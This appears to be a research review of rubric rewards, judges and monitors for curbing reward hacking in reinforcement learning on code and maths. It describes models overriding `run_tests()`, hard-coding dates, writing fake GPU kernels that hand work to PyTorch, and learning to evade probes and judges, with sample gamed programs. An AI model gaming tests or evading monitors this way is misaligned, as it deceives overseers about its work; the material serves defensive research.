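Rubricon's pruning step flags most criteria that are prohibitions, because a response that says nothing passes them automatically. The obvious criterion against a shortcut, such as "does not store answers", is of this kind. In one worked example, about a friend in anaphylactic shock, the pruning step removed seven criteria, all beginning "Does not". The rank correlation between the rubric's ranking of eight responses and that of a rubric written by physicians then rose from 0.42 to 0.93. Most of the harm seems to have come from one criterion, which penalised a response for stating firmly that the condition was anaphylaxis.

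The *Rubricon* paper is inconsistent on this point. Its guide for writing criteria encourages "Does not..." criteria for likely mistakes, and its pruning step keeps prohibitions that are needed for safety or can't sensibly be phrased positively. A rubric made only of "contains X" criteria encourages padding, and Rubricon's instructions warn that a judge who checks only whether a detail is present will reward invented details. Effects of this kind have been measured in training with presence-based criteria.

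Mehta and colleagues offer what looks like a compromise. Their reward has three parts:

r = (share of required criteria met) + α · (share of bonus criteria met) − β · (share of penalty criteria violated)

A response that avoids a penalty earns nothing for doing so. However, the instruction-following run used α = β = 0, so it did not test this idea. Switching from a bonus to a penalty also makes no difference by itself under GRPO. Adding 0.2 for obeying a prohibition, instead of subtracting 0.2 for breaking it, raises every rollout's reward by 0.2, and GRPO cancels that shift when it subtracts the group's mean. Whether an empty program scores below an honest attempt therefore depends on the other parts of the reward.

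Tests can do that. Take a rubric of four prohibitions, and a function that raises `ValueError` whatever the input. It obeys all four, so its rubric score is 1.0, and it passes one of the five tests. The table compares it with two honest attempts under two ways of using the tests:

| Program | Tests passed | Prohibitions obeyed | Tests + rubric | Rubric counts only if all tests pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
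| Complete | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Honest, with the month-name bug | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Always raises an error | 1 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Honest first attempt, with one false alarm | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.95 | 0 |

The last column gives no reward to a program that fails a test. If the two scores are added instead, the useless function still scores higher than the weak honest attempt, and on a hard task a group may contain nothing better. Requiring the code to pass the tests removes the reward for doing nothing, but it also removes the reward for the nearly correct program.

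That requirement does not make prohibitions sufficient. This program passes all five tests:

```python
from datetime import date

def parse_date(text):
    if "2026" in text:
        return date(2026, 3, 7)
    if "2024" in text:
        return date(2024, 2, 29)
    raise ValueError(text)
```

A program that returns 7 March for every date in 2026 contains no lookup table and none of the test strings, so a prohibition worded against either would miss it. The positive criteria catch it because it gives the wrong answer for every other date that year. For code, it is probably best to give weight to positive criteria about what must work and to treat prohibitions as vetoes. A program that does nothing then earns no points for avoiding prohibited behaviour, and the weighted criteria cover shortcuts that the writer did not foresee.

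Vetoes also need protection from automatic pruning. Rubricon compares responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and computes for each criterion

e = (share of the stronger model's responses that meet it) − (share of the weaker model's that do).

The filter removes a criterion if e is below −0.10, because a criterion that weak responses meet more often is probably rewarding the wrong thing. But the stronger model may be the one that games the metric. On the train-labelling task of Helff and colleagues, GPT-5 listed answers and GPT-4o did not. Suppose a stronger model stored answers in 20% of its programs and a weaker one never did. The criterion "does not store answers" would be met by 80% of the stronger model's programs and all of the weaker model's, so e would be 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 and the filter would delete the criterion.

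Tkachenko and colleagues also see little value in criteria that every sample response meets, since future responses are unlikely to fail them. That is reasonable for health advice, but when a model is being trained to write code, a shortcut that appears in no sample can become common once a single rollout earns a reward for it.

### Static rules, instrumented runs and judges

A static rule inspects the code or the list of changed files without running anything. An instrumented run executes the code, possibly on new inputs, and records what the code reads, calls or returns.

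| Check | Cost | Typical misses | Typical false alarms | Best for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static rule | Almost nothing | Stored strings in disguise, for example built from pieces at run time | A table of month names; a test date quoted as an example | Changed files, forbidden imports and calls |
| Instrumented run | One or more runs in a sandbox | Code that the inputs never reach; programs that detect the recorder | Routine library activity, such as loading `strptime` | What the program reads, calls and returns |
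| Judge | One model call per criterion, or one per rubric | Gaming that looks like poor engineering | Honest but unusual code | Whether the program works out its answer |

The entries for static rules and instrumented runs are based on reasoning about the date parser, not on measured error rates. EvilGenie, the contest-problem benchmark, had no instrumented run of this kind.

More evidence supports using judges. Gabor and colleagues report good counts for them on EvilGenie, but these rest on 12 true cases, too few to rank the better judges. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on a clear problem, when it mistook a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter for a heuristic.

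*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examines why judges miss gaming in longer rollouts. Judges often treated a degenerate implementation as an engineering weakness, even when the prompt was more explicit about what to look for. They also tended to excuse inefficient code when the agent was open about the inefficiency. In most correct detections, the judge cited specific evidence, such as a hard-coded pattern or an error handler that silently passes. Asking the judge to quote the offending line is therefore worth trying, although the benchmark shows only that quoting correlated with correct detection. False alarms were less of a problem, since the judges unanimously flagged only 3.5% of harmless rollouts.

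A judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. Tkachenko and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with experts on more than 3,400 verdicts about finance, consulting and physics. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When it graded the same material eight times, its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the criteria, so asking it again would correct few of its errors. A policy can also learn a stable error much more easily than a random one. The criteria were hard (non-experts agreed with the experts less than the judge did), and verdicts about short programs may well be more accurate.

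For the date parser, this suggests running the code to check a criterion whenever a run can settle it. Four of the six criteria are about whether the function gives the right result on new dates, so they don't need a judge. Because the reward counts these results, the new dates are no longer held-out tests, and measuring gaming later will require a separate set that stays out of the reward. The four criteria should carry weights rather than vetoes, since an honest bug can fail them. In EvilGenie, every honest program that passed the visible tests but failed on held-out ones failed exactly one held-out test.

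The judge then only has to decide whether the program works out the date or has stored it. Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a quick first filter, so that fewer solutions need a judge. That works here, because a program that converts dozens of newly drawn dates in every format is almost certainly not relying on stored answers. The judge needs to read only the programs that pass the visible tests but fail on some of the new dates, which include both the mixture and the program that looks for "2026". The filter is less reliable where good test inputs are hard to generate, and some heuristic programs in EvilGenie passed it. Checks for GPU kernels, where a single shortcut can produce a large speedup, combine several layers.

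### Attacking the rubric before training

A writer's list of shortcuts stops at what the writer can think of. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate the search with a method called RubricArmor, in which language models attack a rubric and repair it before any training starts. (The team is not the one behind Rubric Dropout.) Each round goes as follows:

1. An attacker writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion and still fail the task, and it names the defect.
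2. A verifier grades the answer against each criterion. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model changes the rubric. The change stands if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria have survived.

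The process ends after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted change. If a date rubric contained only prohibitions, the program that looks for "2026" would be a successful attack, and the repair would add or reword a criterion so that the program fails.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one is known to be better. A rubric gets a pair right if the better answer scores higher, and a tie counts as half. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, rubrics that a model wrote in one go were right 70.1% of the time, the best competing method reached 74.0%, and RubricArmor reached 77.1%.

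The gains on code were smaller:

| Set of pairs | Written in one go | RubricArmor | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeBench, coding | 69.2% | 72.6% | 3.4 |
| RM-Bench, code | 69.0% | 71.7% | 2.7 |
| Average of all nine sets | 70.1% | 77.1% | 7.0 |

Only the safety set improved less than these two. The scores on the JudgeBench coding set are consistent with a total of 73 pairs. If that is the total, the gain is two and a half pairs, which could easily be chance. The results may be weaker because the verifier reads programs without running them, and a better criterion does not help if the verifier cannot tell whether the code meets it.

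In ablations, Yang and colleagues switched off parts of the method. Average accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects and wrote no answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but were not deliberately bad. The full method reached 77.1%, which suggests that people who write rubrics by hand would benefit from writing out the gamed program and grading it instead of only imagining it. The repairs mostly improved existing criteria, and the average rubric on JudgeBench grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

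Rubricon includes a similar step, which generates the weakest plausible response that still meets every criterion and turns its defects into new criteria. In the first round of refinement, this step improved the rubrics' agreement with expert rubrics more than any other, raising the average rank correlation from 0.362 to 0.388.

Both teams then trained models with their rubrics. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 queries from real chatbot conversations, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general chat benchmarks. Some margins were narrow. On one benchmark, RubricArmor raised Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate from 39.95% to 42.43%, while the best competing rubrics raised it to 42.15%. The models trained with RubricArmor also had the highest average scores on a set of difficult health conversations. Tkachenko and colleagues trained and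 tested only on health questions, where the model trained with their rubrics scored 0.739, compared with 0.708 for the strongest alternative. Neither team trained a policy that could raise its reward by gaming a test suite.

RubricArmor's quality judge can make mistakes, and Yang and colleagues warn that these mistakes pass into the repaired rubric. In code generation, a grader can often reduce this risk by running the attacker's program on new inputs to confirm the defect.

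## Combining the rubric with the metric

Training needs a single reward for each rollout, so a developer with a metric score *m* and a rubric score *q* has to turn them into one number. Four rules are common:

| Rule | Reward | Effect on a solution flagged as gamed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | m + λq | Earns less for the rubric but keeps its full metric score |
| Gate | m, or m + λq, if every veto criterion holds; otherwise 0 | Earns nothing |
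| Penalty | m − P if the judge flags gaming; otherwise m | Loses a fixed amount |
| Screening | m, with flagged rollouts dropped from the update | Has no direct influence on training |

Developers can mix these rules. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images. The reward is α · (answer score) + (1 − α) · (rubric score), but a response that falls into a listed pitfall loses both parts. Hugging Face's tutorial *Rubrics* covers ready-made components for weighted sums and gates in OpenEnv, a library of training environments.

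### How much weight the rubric needs

Under a weighted sum, an honest solution beats a gamed one when

m_honest + λ · q_honest > m_gamed + λ · q_gamed.

If the honest solution has the higher rubric score, this holds for every λ above

λ* = (m_gamed − m_honest) / (q_honest − q_gamed).

Suppose the gamed solution passes every test and scores 0.2 on the rubric, as the lookup table for the list task did, while an honest but unfinished solution passes 60% of the tests and scores 0.9. Then λ* = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57. Any positive weight would favour the honest solution if it also passed every test, but no weight would help if the rubric scored both solutions the same.

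It is easy to give the rubric too little weight. The example in the OpenEnv tutorial gives tests a weight of 0.7 and code style 0.3, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.43. If a rubric replaced the style check, the gamed solution would score 0.76 and the honest one 0.69.

A weight just above λ* is enough for best-of-N selection, where only the ranking matters. It may not be enough for GRPO, which reinforces every rollout that scores above the group's mean, because a gamed solution can score above the mean while still scoring below an honest one. For example, a group might contain two copies of the gamed solution, the honest one, and a failed attempt that passes no tests but scores 0.7 on the rubric. The table shows how far each reward is from the group's mean.

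| Rule | Each gamed solution | Honest solution | Failed attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metric alone | +0.35 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| Sum, λ = 1 | +0.05 | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| Sum, λ = 2 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Gate on the metric | −0.15 | +0.45 | −0.15 |
| Screening, metric alone | dropped | +0.30 | −0.30 |

The metric alone discourages the honest solution. At λ = 1, the honest solution earns 1.5, the two gamed solutions earn 1.2 each and the failed attempt earns 0.7. The mean is 1.15, so training still slightly reinforces the gamed solutions. They fall below the mean only when λ exceeds about 1.17. If the honest solution were replaced by a second failed attempt, λ would have to exceed 2. But when λ exceeds 3.25, the failed attempt in the original group rises above the mean, and training reinforces code that passes nothing. The best weight therefore depends on how often the model succeeds,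 which changes as it trains.

Tian and colleagues use a variant that partly adjusts for this. They standardise the answer score and each rubric criterion separately within the group, then add them. If we standardise *m* and *q* separately in the example and weight them equally, each gamed solution gets an advantage of −0.12. The rubric scores vary less than the test scores in this group, so dividing each by its own spread has the same effect as raising λ to about 1.33. The drawback is that one mistake by the judge counts as much as a real difference when all the other rollouts score the same on that criterion. In their ablations, the full method did better than one summed reward, but the full method also credits particular parts of a response, and the experiments were about images rather than gaming.

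Changing the rubric's weight doesn't help when every rollout for a prompt gets the same rubric score, because the weighted sum then ranks the solutions by the metric alone. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that after 600 training steps, all eight responses to a prompt received full rubric marks in 41.2% of groups.

The rubric score is usually a weighted sum too, so it has the same weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. It proposes grouping criteria that must all hold and scoring each group as one item. This suits criteria that are worth little separately, and the rest of the rubric still allows partial credit.

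### When a gate is better

Weighted sums are least reliable when the metric has no upper limit. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* discusses this for AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and a search keeps the versions that score well. A user may express a constraint as a soft penalty:

objective = score − w · penalty.

The search can then find programs that ignore the constraint because they gain more in score than they lose to the penalty. Google Cloud recommends raising *w* substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions which break the constraint are invalid regardless of score. It also expects users to need two or three trial runs to calibrate the weights of a combined score. The guidance includes no measurements, but the arithmetic supports it. If a valid program is 3 times faster than the baseline and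 an invalid one is 10 times faster, the penalty must exceed 7. If the search later finds an invalid program that is 50 times faster, the penalty must exceed 47.

A gate handles both programs without any calibration. Under the same guidance, the evaluator returns no score for code that contains forbidden operations, which is in effect a gate. This is more dependable than a written ban in the problem description, which the models can ignore. TritonRL, a method for training models to write GPU kernels, also uses a gate.

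Gates also have drawbacks, one of which is that they lose information. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that a reward for GRPO should differ whenever responses differ in quality, and should not reduce partial credit to a binary result. In the group above, a gate on the metric gives the failed attempt and the gamed solutions the same reward of 0. A gate on the sum m + q would separate them, but the failed attempt would then score 0.7, above the mean of 0.55, so training would reinforce it.

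A gate also gives no signal when every rollout in a group is gamed and the judge catches them all, because every reward is 0 and so every advantage is 0. A larger penalty doesn't help. GRPO subtracts the mean, so four rewards of −5 also give advantages of 0. If the judge misses one gamed solution in a group of four, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the missed solution gets an advantage of about +1.73. This is worse than no signal, because training then favours whatever made that solution hard to detect. A gate should therefore be in place before gaming becomes common, while most groups still contain honest attempts.

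A rubric can combine a gate with weights, as the date parser's does. The order of the checks then affects how much compute grading uses. OpenEnv's `Sequential` component stops as soon as one check returns 0, so a developer can put the checks that need little compute first and call the judge only on code that passes them.

### How accurate the judge must be

So far the judge has made no mistakes. Suppose now that the metric is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise, that gamed solutions always pass, and that an honest attempt passes with probability *p*. The judge misses a share *b* of gamed solutions and raises a false alarm on a share *a* of honest ones. Under a gate, the expected rewards are

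- gaming: b
- an honest attempt: p(1 − a).

Gaming has a higher expected reward than trying to solve the task when b > p(1 − a), where b is the share of gamed solutions the judge misses, p is the model's chance of solving the task, and a is the share of correct solutions the judge rejects. On a hard task with p = 0.1 and a = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.095. A judge that catches 90% of gamed solutions has b = 0.1, so gaming still has a slightly higher expected reward. If the model never solves the task, p is 0 and gaming has the higher expected reward for any b above zero.

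A penalty of 1 can mean two things here, with very different results:

| Score of a flagged solution | Gaming, with 90% caught | Honest attempt | Share the judge must catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (gate) | 0.10 | 0.095 | 90.5% |
| Metric minus 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 95% |
| −1 (gate plus a penalty of 1) | −0.80 | 0.045 | about 48% |

Subtracting 1 from the metric lowers the score of a detected gamed solution from 1 to 0, so it deters gaming no more than the gate does. It is slightly worse overall because an honest attempt that fails the tests and is wrongly flagged scores −1 instead of 0. Subtracting 1 after the gate has set the score to 0 makes getting caught worse than failing, so even a judge that misses half the gaming is good enough.

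The penalty also lowers the expected reward of honest attempts, because the judge sometimes flags them by mistake. With a 5% false-alarm rate, their expected reward turns negative once *p* falls below about 5.3%. A program that does nothing and never triggers the judge would then score better than a real attempt. A large penalty therefore needs a low false-alarm rate, especially on hard tasks.

### Penalties and screening in a training run

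*Steering RL Training* (2025) tested these rules on a coding task with a deliberate loophole. The grader checks each solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`, but if the model's code defines its own `run_tests()`, that version replaces the real one. The prompt mentions the function's name but not that it can be replaced. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. A correct solution earned a reward of 3.0, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5.

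Before training, the model gamed the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, it gamed the tests on 79% of evaluation problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. Some of the replacement functions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and others tested only the examples in the problem statement.

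*Steering RL Training* compared four kinds of monitor. Each one acts as a rubric with a single criterion, "does not game the tests":

- a ground-truth monitor that knows whether the code passes the real tests
- the same monitor with some labels flipped at random, to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, that reads the problem and the answer.

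Each monitor was combined with a penalty of 3.0, equal to the reward for a correct solution, and with screening. Every combination had three training runs.

With the ground-truth monitor, gaming stayed near 0% with the penalty and reached 0.9% with screening, and both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Some gaming persisted under screening even though every gamed rollout was removed, apparently because screening left in correct solutions that also replaced the test function, so training kept reinforcing that habit.

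Penalties also held up better than screening when the monitor was less accurate. Across all the monitors, gaming rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. The judge's accuracy fell to about 50% during training, but it still caught 85% to 95% of gamed solutions. Using the judge for penalties gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in gaming.

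When a monitor screens out most of the rollouts, the few gamed ones it misses make up a larger share of what remains, a weakness that the simple reward sums do not have. In one run with the probe, screening removed more than half of the rollouts, and gaming soon dominated the updates.

Inaccurate monitors also hurt the model's ability to solve problems. Final performance correlated with monitor accuracy at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At the same accuracy, screening cost about 2.3 percentage points less performance. That is plausible, since screening discards a wrongly flagged solution while a penalty teaches the model to avoid it. The judge caused significant losses under both rules. (The study also tried prompting the model to game the tests during training and removing the prompt afterwards, which gave modest and very variable protection.)

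One of the penalty runs shows the threshold at work. The monitor was right 90% of the time, and the average reward for gaming settled at

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

A wrong answer with correct formatting earned 0.5. Gaming was therefore the best option on problems the model couldn't solve, and the run ended with a high rate of gaming. A penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average reward for gaming to 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.1, below the reward for a wrong answer. *Steering RL Training* suggests this remedy but did not test it, and warns that it would more severely punish solutions wrongly flagged as gaming.

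Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per setting and twice as many steps. They estimate that honest attempts earned an average reward of about 1.25 when the solve rate was 35%, compared with 0.8 for gaming. At the model's starting solve rate of 20%, the same calculation also gives 0.8 for honest attempts. Gaming and honest work were therefore about equally rewarded at the start, and honest work earned more only as the model improved.

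This suggests that easier problems should reduce gaming, and they did. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in gaming, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where the model initially solved 49% of the problems. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set made little difference.

Wong and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty. Penalties of half the reward for a correct solution did not reduce gaming. A solution that the monitor caught still earned 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, four times the reward for a wrong answer. Heavier penalties suppressed gaming better but created other problems. When the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had double weight, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only incorrect answers.

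The results for real monitors were much less encouraging in this larger experiment. Most runs with a probe or judge penalty still ended in gaming, whereas the probe penalty in *Steering RL Training* had prevented it in all three runs. The probes' training data probably explains much of the difference. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, and the later one on other kinds of data, as it would have to be if developers didn't know about the loophole (if they did, they should simply close it). The longer runs may also have given the model more time to evade the monitor.

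Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to writing biographies, where the model could gain reward by inventing facts. An ordinary judge penalty had no effect. Combining a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier examples cut the rate of gaming by 86.2 percentage points. However, they emphasise that no method they tested fully removed gaming without some loss of performance.

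### Replacing the metric: a test in mathematics

A developer could also drop the metric and reward only the rubric score, which is the limit as λ becomes very large. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Their work is the closest test outside code, because a model can reach the right final answer by invalid reasoning, much as a program can pass its tests without solving the task.

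In the most striking cases, which Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, the derivation fails but the correct answer appears anyway. They suspect that the model remembers many of these answers, which would then play the same role as entries in a lookup table. When they made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, and for 63% of those with other kinds of flawed solution.

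Their Rubric Reward Model works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem. The rubric must accept any valid method and require explicit links between steps.
2. Gemini scores a range of solutions against these rubrics.
3. A small model learns to reproduce the scores. It starts from examples and then trains with the reward 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10.
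4. The small model's score becomes the reward for training another model to solve problems.

The comparison model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Mang and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and measured the share of problems with at least one solution that was both correct and soundly argued. The share was 26.7% with the answer reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Slips that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions had become longer and more detailed.

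Gemini wrote the rubrics and also judged the final solutions, so the rubric-trained model may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini. A human check of 859 solutions found no sign that Gemini favoured that model. Gemini missed 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed and wrongly rejected about 17% of the sound ones, at similar rates for both models.

These results show that a rubric reward can reduce answers reached by unsound shortcuts. They provide little evidence about how to combine it with a metric, because the main experiments had no separate reward for the answer. A mixture of three-quarters rubric reward and one-quarter answer reward appears only in a comparison of response lengths. Also, 17.6% of the solutions that the scoring model gave full marks were flawed. Code would still need tests to catch failures that appear only at run time.

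### Why two imperfect measures can beat one

A gate rewards a wrong program only if the tests and the judge both accept it. Suppose that out of 1,000 wrong programs, the tests accept 100 and the judge also accepts 100. If their errors are independent, only 10 programs get past both. If they make exactly the same errors, all 100 do, and the judge adds nothing. In general,

P(both accept) = P(tests accept) × P(judge accepts, given that the tests accept).

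The last factor is the one to measure, because a judge may reliably reject programs that crash and still be useless as a gate if it accepts every program that passes the tests. Its accuracy should therefore be measured on gamed programs that pass the tests. Requiring programs to pass both the tests and the judge also rejects more correct work. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct programs independently, about 9.8% fail at least one.

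A weighted sum uses the second measure less effectively, because a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other. At λ = 0.43, the gamed solution in the earlier example won even though its rubric score was correct.

The two checks may be independent at the start of training but not stay that way. The 10 programs that get past both checks earn the full reward, so training makes programs like them more common. How quickly this happens depends on whether the judge's errors follow a pattern. If the judge misses a random 10% of gamed solutions, no way of writing the code makes a miss more likely, and a large enough penalty makes gaming earn less reward on average than not gaming. If it instead catches nine kinds of gaming every time and always misses a tenth kind, its overall miss rate may be the same, but a larger penalty can't discourage the tenth kind because the judge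 never applies it.

Wong and colleagues found evidence for this difference. Their simulated monitors, which were 70% or 90% accurate and made errors at random, matched or outperformed real probes and judges that had been at least as accurate before training. The real monitors had consistent weaknesses that the model could learn to exploit.

Adding a second judge may not add an independent check. In three training runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. When Wong and colleagues gave the same solutions to three other judges not used in training, those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. *RubricArmor* lists using several reward models together among the common defences against over-optimisation, but this has the same limitation when the models share blind spots.

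Checks of different kinds are more likely to fail on different programs. The date parser that looks for "2026" might convince a careless judge, but it fails on almost any new date. A program that detects when it is being tested might pass on new dates, but its source code reveals the detection. Even these checks can make the same errors. A judge that sees the test results may defer to them. If the new dates all come from the same few years as those in the original tests, testing on them will miss the same shortcuts.

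## GPU kernels: the most direct evidence

A GPU kernel is a function that a graphics processor runs in parallel across many pieces of data. Kernels do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning, such as multiplying matrices. PyTorch, a widely used software library, includes kernels for common operations, and engineers write their own when they need more speed. Many use Triton, a language based on Python in which the line `@triton.jit` marks a function as a kernel.

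KernelBench tests whether language models can speed up PyTorch programs by writing custom GPU kernels. Of its 250 tasks, 100 involve a single operation (Level 1), 100 involve a short sequence of operations that one kernel could combine (Level 2), and 50 involve complete neural networks (Level 3). A grader runs the original and new programs on the same random inputs, checks that the outputs match, and compares the running times.

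The task invites gaming because the prompt already contains a correct program. A model can hand the work back to PyTorch and add a kernel for show:

```python
@triton.jit
def copy(src, dst, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    tl.store(dst + i, tl.load(src + i, mask=i < n), mask=i < n)

def multiply(a, b):
    product = torch.matmul(a, b)       # PyTorch does the work
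    out = torch.empty_like(product)
    n = product.numel()
    copy[(triton.cdiv(n, 1024),)](product, out, n, BLOCK=1024)
    return out
```

This program gives the right product for any two matrices, so better test inputs would not expose it. It lacks an implementation property, namely that the custom kernel computes the output. Four teams have trained models with a check for something close to this property, and one of them also trained a model without its check.

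### Banning the library

The simplest check tests whether the code contains the `@triton.jit` marker. AutoTriton, an early model trained to write Triton, got no reward for code without it. The copying program above contains the marker, so it passes.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level alternative to Triton, and scored each correct program 0.3 plus its speedup. In early experiments, a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, often copied the PyTorch program, inherited its methods, or used an error handler to fall back on it. Baronio and colleagues think this happened because the small model could rarely write a correct kernel, so copies were likely to be the only programs that earned a reward. GRPO then strongly reinforces those copies.

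They switched to a stronger base model, QwQ-32B, and the gaming became subtler. On Level 2 tasks, the model wrote kernels for simple operations and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any response that contained a PyTorch functional operator.

This ban takes little effort to enforce and stops a program from using PyTorch to do the work through any name on the list. But PyTorch has many ways to request the same operation, so a list can be incomplete. The ban can also reject legitimate programs, which may need parts of PyTorch. For example, a search for `nn.Linear` would reject a program that creates an `nn.Linear` layer only to store its weights, then passes those weights to a real kernel.

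The finished model, Kevin, solved 82% of 100 evaluation tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B, when each had 16 attempts of eight rounds. The average speedup of the best attempts rose from 0.53 to 1.10. We can't attribute these gains to the ban, because reinforcement learning on kernels would probably have improved the model anyway and the change of base model was also partly meant to reduce gaming. The run shows that training can work with a ban and without a drift penalty, whose weight Baronio and colleagues set to zero so that the model could move freely away from its starting point.

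### TritonRL: a linter and a judge

Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, in two stages. It first learned from about 60,000 examples written by a larger model, then trained with a version of GRPO. The reward in the second stage depends on whether a program is valid:

valid = syntax × func

Both factors are 0 or 1. The syntax factor is 1 if a linter, which applies static rules, finds a function marked `@triton.jit`. The func factor is 1 if the code passes two further checks. A linter must find that the code calls its kernel and does not rely on PyTorch modules, and a judge model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, must find that the code really does the task in Triton.

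The judge's prompt has five rules. The kernel must do all the core computation, change its input meaningfully, and not skip any required step. It must also address a known performance bottleneck and use the GPU's parallelism efficiently. The last two rules are about quality, so a slow kernel that does all the required work could break either of them, and the judge would then report it as cheating.

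Two rewards follow:

R_correct = valid × correct

R_speedup = valid × min(speedup, 2)

A program is correct if it compiles and matches the PyTorch program on five random inputs. Speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the new program's, each averaged over ten runs, and counts as 0 if the program is incorrect. Capping speedup at 2 keeps extreme values from destabilising training, but a genuine elevenfold speedup, which TritonRL achieved on one Level 1 task, then earns no more reward than a twofold one.

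Woo and colleagues apply R_speedup to the model's plan and R_correct to its code, so a sound implementation of a poor plan does not lose reward for being slow. They give the plan's updates a tenth of the weight of the code's, and calculate each advantage by subtracting the group's mean from the reward, without dividing by the spread.

A group of four responses shows what the validity factor does. Suppose that one real kernel has a speedup of 1.5, another has 0.8, a fake one has 1.0 because PyTorch does the computation, and the fourth response fails. The table gives each plan's advantage.

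| Program | Without the validity factor | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real kernel, speedup 1.5 | +0.675 | +0.925 |
| Real kernel, speedup 0.8 | −0.025 | +0.225 |
| Fake kernel, speedup 1.0 | +0.175 | −0.575 |
| Incorrect program | −0.825 | −0.575 |

Without the factor, training would favour the fake kernel over the slower real one. This matters most early in training, because the model will mostly write slow kernels then, while PyTorch's are already well tuned.

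Testing on random inputs cannot replace the judge. In one of the paper's examples, a program is supposed to normalise its input, which means shifting and scaling groups of values to mean 0 and variance 1, but its kernel only copies the input. If the test inputs come from a distribution that already has mean 0 and variance 1, normalising barely changes them, so the copy could pass a test with a loose tolerance.

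#### Invalid code before and after training

Woo and colleagues compared TritonRL with AutoTriton and KernelLLM, another 8-billion-parameter model for writing Triton, using ten programs from each model for each Level 1 task. AutoTriton and KernelLLM wrote functionally invalid code more often than their base models, while TritonRL wrote it less often than its own. TritonRL's base model, Qwen3-8B, wrote valid programs on 70% of first attempts. That rose to 75% after training on examples from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, and to 88% after reinforcement learning. AutoTriton wrote valid programs on 65% of first attempts, and KernelLLM on 32%.

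A second version of TritonRL was first trained on examples generated by GPT-OSS 120B. Its share of valid first attempts fell to 43% after this training, then rose to 69% after reinforcement learning, almost exactly Qwen3-8B's share before either stage.

The changes on Level 2 were larger. The next table gives the share of tasks with at least one valid program in ten attempts.

| Model | Base model | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning |
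| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoTriton | 49% | not reported | 11% |
| KernelLLM | not reported | 3% | no such stage |
| TritonRL, DeepSeek-R1 examples | 38% | 55% | 63% |
| TritonRL, GPT-OSS examples | 38% | 88% | 91% |

AutoTriton's fall from 49% to 11% fits the idea that rewarding a model for correctness and a marker teaches it to write fake kernels. But its training also included a stage of learning from examples, so the reward may not explain the whole fall.

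KernelLLM shows that a model can learn to write fake kernels from examples alone. Its developers trained it on code from PyTorch's compiler and used no reinforcement learning. Woo and colleagues found an example in the training data in which the library performs a convolution and the Triton kernel only adds a constant to each channel. A model that imitates such code will write kernels that do little of the computation, and a check on the reward can't prevent this when training uses no reward.

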